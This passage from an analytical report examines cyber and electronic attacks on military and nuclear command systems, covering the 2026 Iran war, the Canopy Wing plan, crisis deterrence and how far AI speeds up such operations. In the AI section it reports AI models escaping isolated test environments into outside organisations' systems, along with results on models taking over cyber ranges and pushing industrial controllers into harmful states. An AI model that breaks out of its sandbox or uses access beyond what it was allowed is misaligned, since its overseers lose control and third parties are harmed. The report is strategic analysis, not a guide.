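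Many of Iran's targets were American radar and communications equipment. On 28 February Iran struck the headquarters of the U.S. Navy's 5th Fleet in Bahrain, where the investigation found damage to a satellite dish and to the domes that cover antennas. It also found damage to radars and other equipment of THAAD, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles, at one base in Jordan and two sites in the United Arab Emirates. Scanlon (2026) reported in Defense News that in Saudi Arabia Iran damaged five refuelling aircraft on 13 March and an E-3 airborne radar plane on 27 March. Grieco told him that this was "not random". So Iran was also trying to blind its enemy, but with drones and missiles, whereas the Americans had begun with software and jammers. Novelly (2026) reported in *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’* that General Whiting, the head of Space Command,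 acknowledged in August that Iran had hit key radars.

By late April seven American service members had died in strikes on bases in the region, and more than 400 had been injured. CSIS estimated that between 28 February and 8 April American forces fired at least 190 THAAD interceptors (53 percent of the prewar stock) and 1,060 Patriots (43 percent).

Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the images, and other experts thought the damage had not significantly limited the American bombing of Iran. Some of the buildings were empty when Iran hit them because commanders had moved most people out of range. But the 5th Fleet's headquarters had to relocate to Florida, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Iran could not respond.

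### How many launchers survived

The falling rate of fire led some observers to conclude that Iran was nearly disarmed. JINSA predicted in March that Iran might lose the ability to fire medium-range missiles at Israel within days or a week. In early April Israel, the Gulf states and American troops were still facing regular barrages, according to Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. Estimates of the launchers also changed a great deal:

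| Date in 2026 | Estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | About 75% of launch capacity destroyed | JINSA |
| 15 March | 70% of launchers disabled | Israeli military |
| Early April | About 50% intact, possibly including buried ones | US intelligence |
| Early April | 20 to 25% operational, excluding buried ones | Israeli military |
| 11 April | More than half destroyed or blocked underground, many recoverable | US and Israeli officials |
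| 12 May | About 70% of mobile launchers in the field | US intelligence |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a loss. Iran keeps its launchers in tunnels and caves, and bombing an entrance traps a launcher without destroying it. Israel did not count trapped launchers as surviving, while the American total of survivors may have included them. The Pentagon's spokesman called the higher April estimate "completely wrong". But Iran can return a trapped launcher to service, and during the war the attackers were already bombing the bulldozers it used to dig out the entrances. Kyiv Post's *US Intelligence* reported that Iran might use the ceasefire, which the United States announced on 7 April, to recover and repair more launchers.

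By 12 May Iran still had about 70 percent of both its prewar missile stockpile and its mobile launchers, according to assessments described in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This evidence is grade 3 because it comes from anonymous officials' accounts of classified documents. It is also unclear how much of the rise since April came from repairs and how much from better counting. Even so, the assessments are hard to reconcile with the idea that bombing had destroyed most of the force.

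The rate of fire was a poor measure of what Iran had left. If missile launches fell by 90 percent while half of the launchers survived, the average surviving launcher was firing about a fifth as often as on the first day. Even on Israel's lower count of surviving launchers, it was firing less than half as often. Bombing had reduced Iran's fire partly by destroying launchers and partly by making crews afraid to bring them out, and the second effect lasts only while aircraft are overhead. Heinrichs (2026), in *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire*, treats the fall in launches as evidence of how far the campaign had degraded Iran's ability to attack. The fall is good evidence of suppression during those weeks but much weaker evidence of a permanent loss. The Pentagon dates the end of Operation Epic Fury to 5 May, but operations against Iran continued after that,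 according to LaPorta (2026), in *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict*.

### Whether success against Iran carries over to China

Pentagon officials drew confident conclusions from the 2025 raid and the raid on Caracas. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of Cyber Command, told senators that the armed forces now treated a cyber capability "just like we would a kinetic capability", such as a bomb or missile, and were no longer "sprinkling cyber on". Brigadier General Messer said that planners had "pulled cyber operators to the forefront". A Cyber Command spokesperson told The Record that the command was fully equipped to carry out orders "at any time and in any place".

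Erica Lonergan of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, agreed that the raids had gone well and thought it healthy for armed forces to treat cyber attack as routine. She called Iran and Venezuela "ideal use cases for cyber operations as enablers of conventional military operations". But she told The Record that she would not generalise from those two cases to a conflict with an adversary like China.

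Hartman and Messer were mostly describing how well the Americans now plan, while Lonergan was describing how much depends on the enemy, so their views are largely compatible. Only the spokesperson's "any place" contradicts Lonergan. The anonymous official who called the upstream route extraordinarily hard put Iran in the same group as China and Russia, and if Iran is among the four most difficult targets, success there is some evidence for the confident view. But the Americans succeeded in 2025 by finding a way around the difficult part, for a raid that needed less than half an hour over the targets.

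Lonergan made her remark before the 2026 war, which supports it. Caine said that the planning had taken months and in some cases years. The United States chose when to attack, fought alongside Israel's air force, and used cyber attacks, jamming and bombs against more than 1,750 targets in a day. Iran's air defences could not keep the aircraft out, but Iran still launched hundreds of ballistic missiles in the first four days.

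## An American plan against Soviet nuclear command in the 1980s

Unlike Iran, the Soviet Union could have retaliated with thousands of nuclear weapons. In the 1980s, an American research project called Canopy Wing reportedly looked for ways to cut the Soviet high command off from its forces. The plan was never tested in war, and the public account of it comes largely from the East German intelligence service that obtained the documents.

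### What the project involved

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, describe Canopy Wing as a special access program, the American term for a secret with tighter controls than ordinary top-secret material. They list five features:

- short-circuiting communications and weapons with microscopic carbon fibres, among other things
- jamming Soviet communications just before an attack, so that a counterattack would be impossible
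- destroying command centres, including hardened bunkers, with precision-guided weapons
- using computer-simulated voices to replace real orders to aircraft and the submarine fleet with false ones
- using the transmitters of Radio Free Europe, Radio Liberty and Voice of America, American stations that broadcast to the Soviet bloc, to create interference

Most of this is electronic attack and bombing. The simulated voices come closest to a cyber attack, because they would have fed false information into a working system. They would presumably also have needed the right codes, since armed forces require more than a familiar voice to launch nuclear weapons.

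Jamming alone would have achieved very little. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that an enemy eventually recovers from jamming, and would then rush to ready its weapons, believing an attack was coming. They conclude that the United States would have used Canopy Wing only together with a strike on the Soviet nuclear forces. The jamming would have had to last until the American missiles landed, about half an hour for those fired from the United States. The United States would have had only one chance, because the Soviets would have rebuilt their links differently afterwards.

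It is unclear how far the project got. Gartzke and Lindsay took their list from a 2014 article by Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA historian. The article's title calls Canopy Wing a "war plan", but there is no public evidence that the United States built the equipment, tested it or made it part of its war plans. The line about making a counterattack impossible describes what the project was meant to achieve.

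American planners had reason to think such an attack might work, because their own system was weak. Gartzke and Lindsay quote a declassified official history in which a Strategic Air Command task group called America's warning and communications systems "fragile" in 1979. Two years later, a Pentagon report found that the United States could not be sure its leaders would survive a surprise attack and stay in contact with the nuclear forces. Planners who knew this may well have looked for the same weakness on the other side. If they found it, they would still have had to exploit it, and Lindsay (2019) wrote that the difficulty of getting into a nuclear command system remotely and controlling it covertly "cannot be overstated".

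### James Hall and the missing documents

James Hall, a U.S. Army signals intelligence analyst, is usually named as the source of the leak. From 1982 Hall worked at the listening station on the Teufelsberg, a hill in West Berlin. He carried secret documents out in shopping bags, photocopied them and sold the copies to East Germany and the Soviet Union, reportedly for about $300,000. A Turkish car mechanic, Hüseyin Yıldırım, was his courier. In December 1988 Hall told an FBI agent posing as his new Soviet handler that he had been selling secrets for six years. A court-martial sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

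Hall's treason is therefore well established, although accounts differ on when it began. *Part Six*, an online history that quotes two retired officers of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, gives 1982. A surviving East German database lists his reports from October 1980, and other accounts say 1983. The 1982 date fits both his posting to Berlin and his confession.

Whether he sold Canopy Wing is less certain. He did hand over American plans for electronic warfare in a future war, so it would have been typical of what he sold. But Gartzke and Lindsay do not name him, and write only that an East German intelligence officer got the documents "allegedly from a NATO source". That might loosely describe an American soldier in Germany, or it might mean someone else, such as Rainer Rupp, an East German spy inside NATO's headquarters in Brussels.

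The original papers would help to settle this, but outsiders can't see them. East Germany's foreign intelligence service destroyed most of its files in 1989 and 1990. The surviving database shows who supplied each report and how the service rated it, but does not contain the reports. In 1992 Germany returned to the NSA almost all of the 13,088 pages that Hall had sold to the Stasi, and kept a few hundred under top-secret classification.

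The list of five features therefore effectively rests on Fischer's article alone, which depends on East German sources. The list is roughly grade 3. Hall's conviction makes it more believable that East Germany obtained papers of this kind, but does not confirm what these particular papers contained.

### How the Eastern side reacted

According to the title of Fischer's article, the plan "gave the East Germans goose bumps". This too comes from the East German side, and retired spies have a reason to stress how alarming their best find was. The database is better evidence of what they thought at the time, because it was not written for the public. It lists 232 reports from Hall, and the service gave 169 of them its top mark. These marks show how highly the service valued Hall's material as a whole, but not what it thought of Canopy Wing.

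Hall's documents also helped Soviet forces prepare countermeasures against American electronic warfare. If Canopy Wing was among them, the Soviets may have fixed some of the weaknesses it was supposed to exploit. What they changed, if anything, is not publicly known.

The Eastern services were already looking for signs of a surprise attack. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents translated Stasi files on Project RYaN, a joint effort with the Soviet KGB from 1981 to 1989. Its aim was to detect preparations for a "decapitation" strike, one that destroys a country's leadership before it can give orders. Project RYaN began the year before Hall arrived at the Teufelsberg, so nothing he sold from there could have prompted it. But a document describing how to silence the high command would have looked like confirmation.

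A CIA study (1997) concluded that the Soviet fear was probably real, though some historians have wondered whether it was propaganda. The study also found that the Soviets seemed to be reacting partly to American naval and air operations near their borders, which used concealment and deception to defeat Soviet early warning. Fischer wrote that study too, so it is not an independent check on his account of Canopy Wing. It does suggest that the Soviets had grounds for suspicion even without any stolen documents.

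### Why a secret advantage does not deter

Canopy Wing would have been useful to the United States only while the Soviet Union did not know about it. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that most cyber attacks on nuclear command depend on secrecy in the same way, and that this makes them dangerous in a crisis.

The argument starts with the fact that nuclear states display their weapons openly. Soviet leaders paraded missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés and let satellites photograph their submarine bases. This openness did them little harm, because an enemy who knows all about a missile still can't reliably stop it. It also gave both sides a similar idea of what a war would do to them. Governments that agree about how a war would go can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

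A plan to silence the enemy's command can't be displayed as a threat. If American diplomats had told the Soviets during a crisis that the United States could cut off their high command, a vague warning would have sounded like a bluff. A convincing one would have had to include details that Soviet engineers could have used to change codes or add other links. Gartzke and Lindsay compare this to Japan's position before Pearl Harbor. Japan could not use its planned attack as a threat, because the Americans would have dispersed their fleet.

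So the attacker keeps quiet, and the two governments enter the crisis with different beliefs about who would win. The attacker thinks it has no need to back down. The other side relies on weapons it may be unable to fire, and takes risks it would avoid if it knew about the weakness. Its allies may do the same, because they think it can protect them.

A simple calculation shows why this makes war more likely. In a nuclear standoff, each side holds out in the hope that the other will give way, and the chance of war grows as they do so. If a state gains *G* by winning the dispute and loses *L* in a nuclear war, holding out is worthwhile only while the total risk of war is below

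*G* / (*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 1 and *L* is 19 for both sides, each will accept a risk of up to 5 percent. If one side then secretly disables much of the other's command system and expects to lose only 4 in a war, its limit rises to 20 percent. If the other side knew this, it would see that it was bound to give way first, and it could settle at once. Because it doesn't know, it holds out until the risk reaches 5 percent, and both sides run a one-in-twenty risk of nuclear war that they could have avoided. If the weaker side cares more about the dispute and values winning at 4, it will hold out until the risk reaches 17 percent.

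### What happens if the victim notices

The outcome also depends on whether the victim detects the intrusion and can repair the damage. Gartzke and Lindsay set out the possibilities roughly like this:

| What the victim knows | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Notices nothing | Deterrence holds | High risk of war |
| Believes it has found one and can't fix it | Attacker can bluff, or victim fires early | Attacker can demand concessions, or victim fires early |
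| Believes it has found one and fixed it | Growing mistrust | Growing mistrust |

A victim might fire early because it fears it will soon be unable to fire. Either a real attack or a false alarm can cause that fear. Even after a successful repair, some harm remains because the victim has learned what its opponent was preparing to do.

Gartzke and Lindsay think the most dangerous crisis is one between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong state is more likely to break into its opponent's nuclear command system and the weak one is less likely to notice. They think a crisis between the United States and Russia would be safer, but because Canopy Wing existed, they are not "terribly optimistic" even about that.

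If the Soviets did learn of Canopy Wing and fix the weaknesses, the case belongs in the bottom row of the table. It also illustrates a danger missing from the table, that the attacker may not know its secret is out. The United States did not arrest Hall until the end of 1988, so for several years American planners could have gone into a crisis counting on an advantage they had already lost, although nobody has shown that they were counting on it.

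Some experimental evidence suggests that this kind of confidence is dangerous. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), a war-game study, found that overconfidence in cyber attacks encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces. A state's own weaknesses encouraged players to automate launches or authorise others in advance to order them, but this was a lesser danger, according to the study. Players don't risk their own cities, so real leaders might be more careful. But the result supports Gartzke and Lindsay's claim about the attacker, and it would apply even if the attacker's advantage were imaginary.

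### When the enemy knows and still can't fix it

The argument assumes that a state can repair a weakness soon after learning of it. Gartzke and Lindsay cite Stuxnet, which they say "was patched within weeks of its discovery". That fits the flaws in Windows better than the ones in Siemens's equipment, one of which took two years to fix. Much of Canopy Wing didn't depend on software flaws. A state that expects jamming can build extra links, but it can't make radio immune to interference, and new cables and transmitters take time to install.

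An attacker could reveal a weapon of this kind and still be able to use it, at least for a while. Gartzke and Lindsay accept this, and give the example of devices hidden in hardware that is hard to reach. But they argue that the advantage would usually be brief, and that the victim could withdraw any concession after making repairs. Warning a nuclear state that it was about to lose control of its weapons might also lead it to fire them.

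### Advertising skill without details

A state can also build a general reputation for hacking without revealing a particular method. Gartzke and Lindsay think the United States probably gained something from the exposure of Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA, though both dismayed many American officials. Since the raid on Caracas, American officials have deliberately advertised their cyber operations.

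A reputation like this may discourage an enemy from starting a crisis. It is much less useful once a crisis has begun, because the enemy then needs to know whether its own orders will get through at that moment, and a state can claim to have broken into enemy systems whether or not it has.

Reputation could still make crises safer if it made the enemy doubt its weapons, because the two sides' beliefs would be closer together. Gartzke and Lindsay expect that states will still usually underestimate their vulnerability. They offer little evidence, and North Korea may be a counterexample, since Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered a search for American interference after launch failures that could have had ordinary causes. But a government that doubts its command links may give local commanders the authority to fire, which makes its weapons harder to disable and an accidental launch more likely.

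## What these operations required and how much of it AI speeds up

Canopy Wing would have needed jammers, forged orders and missiles to work together on the first attempt. Less ambitious operations had fewer things to get right, but they all involved some version of seven steps. The attacker has to learn how the target works, get in, design a payload that fits, test it on a copy of the target, keep it hidden, trigger it at the right time, and find out whether it worked. AI now does some of these steps far faster than people can, but it has made much less difference to those that depend on people, equipment and events outside a computer.

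### Seven steps, case by case

| Step | Natanz, 2007–2010 | Syria, 2007 | North Korea, 2014–2017 | Viasat, 2022 | Iran, 2025 | Caracas, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the target | Layout, sensors, motor speeds | Photographs of the reactor; radars unknown | Unknown | Commercial network and its management tools | NSA intelligence on the network | Months of surveillance |
| Access | A mole, later self-spreading code | Radio; network access unproven | Reportedly through suppliers | Remote login | One outlying device | Unknown for the hackers |
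| Payload | Custom, in two versions | Some jamming; more is unproven | Unknown | The network's own commands | Unknown | Jamming; code unknown |
| Test on a replica | Working centrifuges | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Troops rehearsed; hackers unknown |
| Staying hidden | Nearly three years | One night | Unknown | One night after login | Unknown | Weeks, if hackers were already inside |
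| Timing | Loose | Exact | Tied to North Korea's launches | Close to the invasion | Exact | Exact |
| Confirming the effect | Disputed to this day | Planes returned; cause unclear | Nearly impossible | Modems went offline | Bombers returned; cause unclear | Aircraft returned; cause unclear |

No full timetable for any of these operations is public, but the known dates suggest that writing code was seldom the slowest part. At Natanz, the longest known gap was about a year and a half, between the first tests of the sabotage code and the mole's delivery of it. The developers may have spent some of that time improving the code, but they were probably also waiting for a way in. Even the tests had required inside knowledge of the plant and a working cascade.

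The Viasat attackers needed little new code because they used the network's own management commands. Which step took them longest is unknown, since a year later Viasat still hadn't learned how they first got into its remote-access device. Montgomery guessed that for Caracas, finding the cyber targets took months and preparing the physical ones took days. Officials said that the 2019 attack on Iran took weeks, if not months, to prepare, and that parts of the 2026 campaign took years, but they didn't say which steps took so long. In 2025 the operators seem to have avoided the slowest step by attacking an outlying device instead of the systems inside the fortified sites.

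Less is known about the other cases. Israel spent more than two years identifying the Syrian reactor, but how long it spent studying Syria's radars is unknown. For North Korea and Canopy Wing, almost every step is unknown.

Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, point out that an attack that supports a battle usually has to be repeatable and on time, so it can tolerate less failure than sabotage like Stuxnet. They also observe that wherever cyber attacks have helped on the battlefield, the attacker was much stronger than the target.

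### Speed, intensity and control

In 2021 the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued that covert cyber operations often disappoint the people who order them because of a "subversive trilemma". An operation can be fast, do a lot of damage, or stay firmly under the attacker's control, but a gain in one of these "tends to produce losses across the other two" (quoted in Bahrami and colleagues).

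This is because the attacker works secretly inside a system that someone else owns and understands better. An attacker who hurries has less time to learn the system and makes more mistakes. Doing more damage means interfering with more of the system, so somebody is more likely to notice. Keeping control, which includes staying hidden and confining the effects to the intended target, takes time and restraint.

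Several of the cases fit this pattern. The early attack on centrifuge pressure at Natanz was slow, well hidden and deliberately mild. The 2009 version spread by itself, which gave the attackers access but also made them lose control of it and led to its discovery. The attack on Viasat disabled tens of thousands of modems in under an hour, but most of the customers it cut off were outside Ukraine.

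Bahrami and colleagues accept that these limits held in the past but attribute them to how much work people can do. Analysts can study only so many targets, a team can run only so many campaigns, and replacing a tool that the enemy has discovered takes time. If so, AI could lift all three limits. (Two of the five authors work for Dreadnode, a company that builds AI agents for cyber attack.) The war in Ukraine offers some support for their explanation, since Russia's attacks faded within weeks partly because it had used up its prepared malware.

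However, they define control differently from Maschmeyer, as a state's ability to repeat an attack and to deter its enemies by threatening one. AI may well make attacks easier to repeat without giving the attacker more control over any single attack. Some of the delay in these operations also isn't caused by a shortage of staff. If code has to stay hidden in a plant for a month to record normal operation, adding analysts won't shorten that month.

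### What AI could do by late 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's weakly defended network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

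Eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder range. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research, and AISI did not deliberately build a route through it. Both OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had not yet tested the newest models from other companies on it.

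*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a range in which a company has three separate Windows networks, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches each computer for attacks. The models started with a network connection but no password, and had to take over the administrator's account in the research network. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so $10,000 would pay for about 60 such runs.

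The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was there to respond to the intrusion. It had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature worked badly in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and no old equipment. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones. But AISI thought a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results.

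AISI also measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, where length means how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that, as of February 2026, this length was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Three months earlier, AISI's estimate was eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so the set can no longer measure the best models well.

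In work with OpenAI, the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real products, which are a harder test than simulated companies. The 226 challenges used current software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found and exploited previously unreported flaws, including one in a widely used database system that let it run its own commands on the server. It solved 39 percent of the hard challenges but none in the "elite" category, and it did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

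OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model met this threshold. Irregular's tests suggest that Astra fell short of the first condition. Zero Energy is closer to the second, although its simulated network had no defenders and was therefore easier to attack than a hardened target.

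Anthropic's models have also improved since April. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across its cyber tests. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2, released in November, is better still at finding flaws. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos 5.2, while the public gets the same model with strong safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

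Since a weapon is a physical machine, tests on industrial controllers are more relevant here than tests on office networks. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, but it got stuck on the office computers and never reached the industrial part. A newer version of the model later completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. As with The Last Ones, AISI gave the model access to an undefended network at the start.

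*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on four real commercial controllers, the same general kind of device that Stuxnet attacked, connected to simulated physical processes. The agents had to push each process into a harmful state and hold it there. They knew the controller's network address and what the process did, but not how to communicate with the controller or which of its variables ran which piece of machinery. They succeeded in 75 of 240 attempts (31 percent), and at least once with every pairing of controller and process. The average attempt took about half an hour.

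In 98 of the attempts, the agent never read valid data from the controller. In another 62, it changed a setting that affected the process but failed to hold the process in the harmful state. Fuller readings from the process seem to have helped. Among agents that had changed a relevant setting, 64 percent of those with fuller readings succeeded, compared with 44 percent of the rest.

Zhou and colleagues gave the agents a network connection to the controller and public software libraries for its protocols. Someone attacking a military radar could not count on having either. None of the study's six milestones involved hiding the damage from the plant's operators, which Langner thought was the most expensive part of developing Stuxnet.

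Outside the laboratory, AI-run intrusions have so far been less inventive. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers are combining cheap AI models with software that security testers wrote for practice attacks. The agency said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker lacked before. This fits the forecast in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI would make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals. States may be running more sophisticated operations that nobody has detected.

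Some of the best public evidence from real networks comes from accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment through an unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It also reports that Claude models had entered three other organisations' systems during tests.

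### Which steps go faster

AI has made it much faster and cheaper to research a target, find flaws in ordinary computers and increasingly in industrial ones, and write code to exploit those flaws. In June 2025, Dubber and Lazar noted in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that language models could already sort public data and map a network, work that used to take analysts days. They found AI tools for all seven stages of a standard description of a cyber attack, but the tools were least reliable in the last stage, when the attacker carries out the intended damage. PLCBench suggests that AI can now manage even that stage against commercial controllers, at least with a live connection.

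Armed forces also use AI to choose what to bomb. Williams notes that Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped the American military select targets for missile strikes on Iran in February 2026. If so, AI is already speeding up the analysis of intelligence in wartime. But somebody still has to collect the intelligence. A human source, for example, told the CIA where Khamenei would be.

Access to isolated equipment has changed much less. Natanz had no internet connection, so a mole had to carry the code in. The Hugging Face incident shows that an isolated network may have a way out that its owners overlooked. But the barrier there was software, and an AI can't hack across a gap with no cable or radio link.

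Isolation also limits what the code can do after it arrives. The most capable models run in data centres, which a payload inside an isolated plant cannot reach, so its makers have to make every decision beforehand, as Stuxnet's did. The agents in PLCBench, by contrast, got their results by trying something, looking at the response and trying again.

Replicas are physical too. AI could not have provided Stuxnet's makers with a cascade of IR-1s or the uranium gas to fill it.

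The tests also show little progress at staying hidden. Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra at 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51 percent on tasks that required evading detection, although Astra did much better than Sol on most of the other tests. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks for testing attacks by AI, found in June that leading systems performed unevenly from run to run. They also triggered honeypots, which are decoy computers meant to expose intruders, and left warning signs when someone was defending the network.

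AI helps slightly with timing, because an AI that loses its access shortly before an attack might find another way in sooner than a human team could. But a simple clock can already trigger a hundred payloads at once, and part of the wait before the Caracas raid was for good weather, which AI can't speed up. Confirming the effect may be difficult for AI, because the agents in PLCBench did better when they could see more of the process, and an attacker outside a missile base may see none of it.

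Amdahl's law, a formula that computer engineers use, shows how much the untouched steps matter. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the operation takes

(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*

of its former time. Imagine an operation that used to take 24 months, and suppose that AI does the software work 100 times faster. If software had been a quarter of the work, the operation would still take about 18 months. If it had been three-quarters, the operation would take about 6. No government has published such a breakdown, but an operation like Stuxnet is probably closer to the first figure.

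The bigger gain may be in how many operations a state can run at once. With AI, a state that had enough experts for one operation at a time might run ten, even if each still took 18 months.

Bahrami and colleagues seem to be right about the limits that came from scarce labour. AI lets an attacker work faster, hit more targets and replace malware that the enemy has found. It has shown little sign yet of improving control in Maschmeyer's sense, and running more intrusions at once gives defenders more chances to notice one. For an attacker who depends on long secrecy, the gains in speed and scale mostly come with a greater risk of discovery. AI has eased that trade-off a good deal for an attacker who wants to do quick, noisy damage to connected systems.

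### What a stronger AI might infer

These obstacles may not be permanent. People have already worked out a lot about secret systems from scraps of information, as Langner did with Natanz, and AI has helped researchers understand fast16.

A much stronger AI might combine purchase records, satellite pictures, stolen emails and intercepted signals to infer what equipment a missile base uses and how it fits together. It might then build a simulation good enough to replace a physical copy. Its skills might extend to hardware, since Anthropic reports that its newest models designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing. An AI could also help with access by identifying the supplier or disgruntled officer most likely to provide it.

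This argument is fairly convincing for commercial equipment, where manuals are public and an attacker can buy a unit to check the simulation against. It is weaker for equipment whose details have never left a secret network. The available evidence may fit several designs equally well, and reasoning alone cannot show which one the enemy built. A simulation can also be wrong without anyone noticing, which the makers of fast16 relied on when they corrupted other people's simulations.

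A payload can fill some gaps in the attackers' knowledge by exploring the system after it arrives, as the agents in PLCBench did. But each wrong guess may disturb the equipment, and a nuclear force's technicians are likely to investigate disturbances.

Confirming that an attack has worked seems the hardest step for intelligence alone to replace. An AI might conclude that a launch computer would very probably reject an order to fire, but the attacker would find out only when the enemy gave the order. The attack reported in 2019 had the same difficulty. Better analysis would make the attacker more confident in the prediction without confirming it, though leaders might act without being certain.

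### The same tools in defenders' hands

Defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own systems. They already have the source code, drawings and equipment, which an attacker would have to steal, and they can test all of them openly. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that large technology companies are now fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. As of early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in the number of flaws attackers exploit.

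Frequent repairs are a particular problem for an attacker who plans to hide and wait. Suppose the attacker's access depends on one flaw, and the defender has a 2 percent chance of fixing it in any given month. The chance that the flaw still works after two years is 0.98²⁴, or about 62 percent. If AI raised the monthly chance of a fix to 10 percent, the chance that the flaw still works after two years would fall to about 8 percent. The attacker would then have to strike sooner or keep finding new ways in, and each new break-in would give the defender another chance to detect the attack.

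But defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, made this argument in September. An attacker loses little if their AI breaks things in the target. A defender's AI has to keep the system running while repairing it, and a bad repair can cause the kind of disruption an attacker wants. According to ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), American officials think a likely reason planes were grounded in November was that an aviation communications network had been patched after AI found problems in it.

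Old equipment is the other difficulty. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with long-standing weaknesses that AI can now uncover. Weapons probably take longer to patch than office computers, because an army has to take a launcher out of service and check that it still fires with the new software.

Age can also protect a weapon, as with the Scud's mechanical guidance. The weapons most at risk may be those of intermediate age, which have computers worth attacking but no longer get updates from their makers.

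### The breach of Cloud One

In November 2026 Reuters reported that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform. *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks* (Ma, 2026) summarises what Reuters' sources said. The intruders used a software flaw to reach the control plane, from which administrators manage the rest of the platform. Cloud One runs scores of applications, including one that combines air-defence radar data from across North America and another that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations. In theory, an intruder with that level of access could check which aircraft were fit to fly or follow shipments of spare parts.

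According to ABC News, a person familiar with the incident told the Associated Press that the breach was a minor nuisance and had not affected any mission-critical or classified systems, but one of Reuters' sources called it "a big deal". The Pentagon has said that its mission-critical operations and applications are safe, and the Air Force would not comment on particular systems.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because someone who reaches the control plane may be able to get into the applications without having done so. But Reuters also reported that it was unclear who the intruders were, how far they got or whether they took any data. If investigators don't know how far the intruders got, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure they reached nothing important. The assurance about classified systems is grade 3, and the Pentagon's more general statement is grade 2.

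The timing of the breach is more worrying than either description of it. The Associated Press's source said the hackers got in early in 2026, while Reuters reported that the Air Force discovered the breach within the past month, during upgrades. If both accounts are right, one of the best-funded armed forces in the world took more than half a year to notice, although the hackers may have left long before the discovery. Neither report says the hackers used AI.

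Other intruders that autumn got into an unclassified CIA system, an FBI crime database and the freezers at American military bases. None of the publicly known breaches reached a weapon. The classified networks may have kept intruders out, or the government may be keeping successful breaches secret. A system that tracks missiles is also very different from one that launches them. An attacker who corrupted Cloud One's records might send the wrong bombs to an airbase and slow an air campaign for days, but this wouldn't stop the missiles in their silos from firing.

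## Whether a nuclear-armed peer could be disarmed this way

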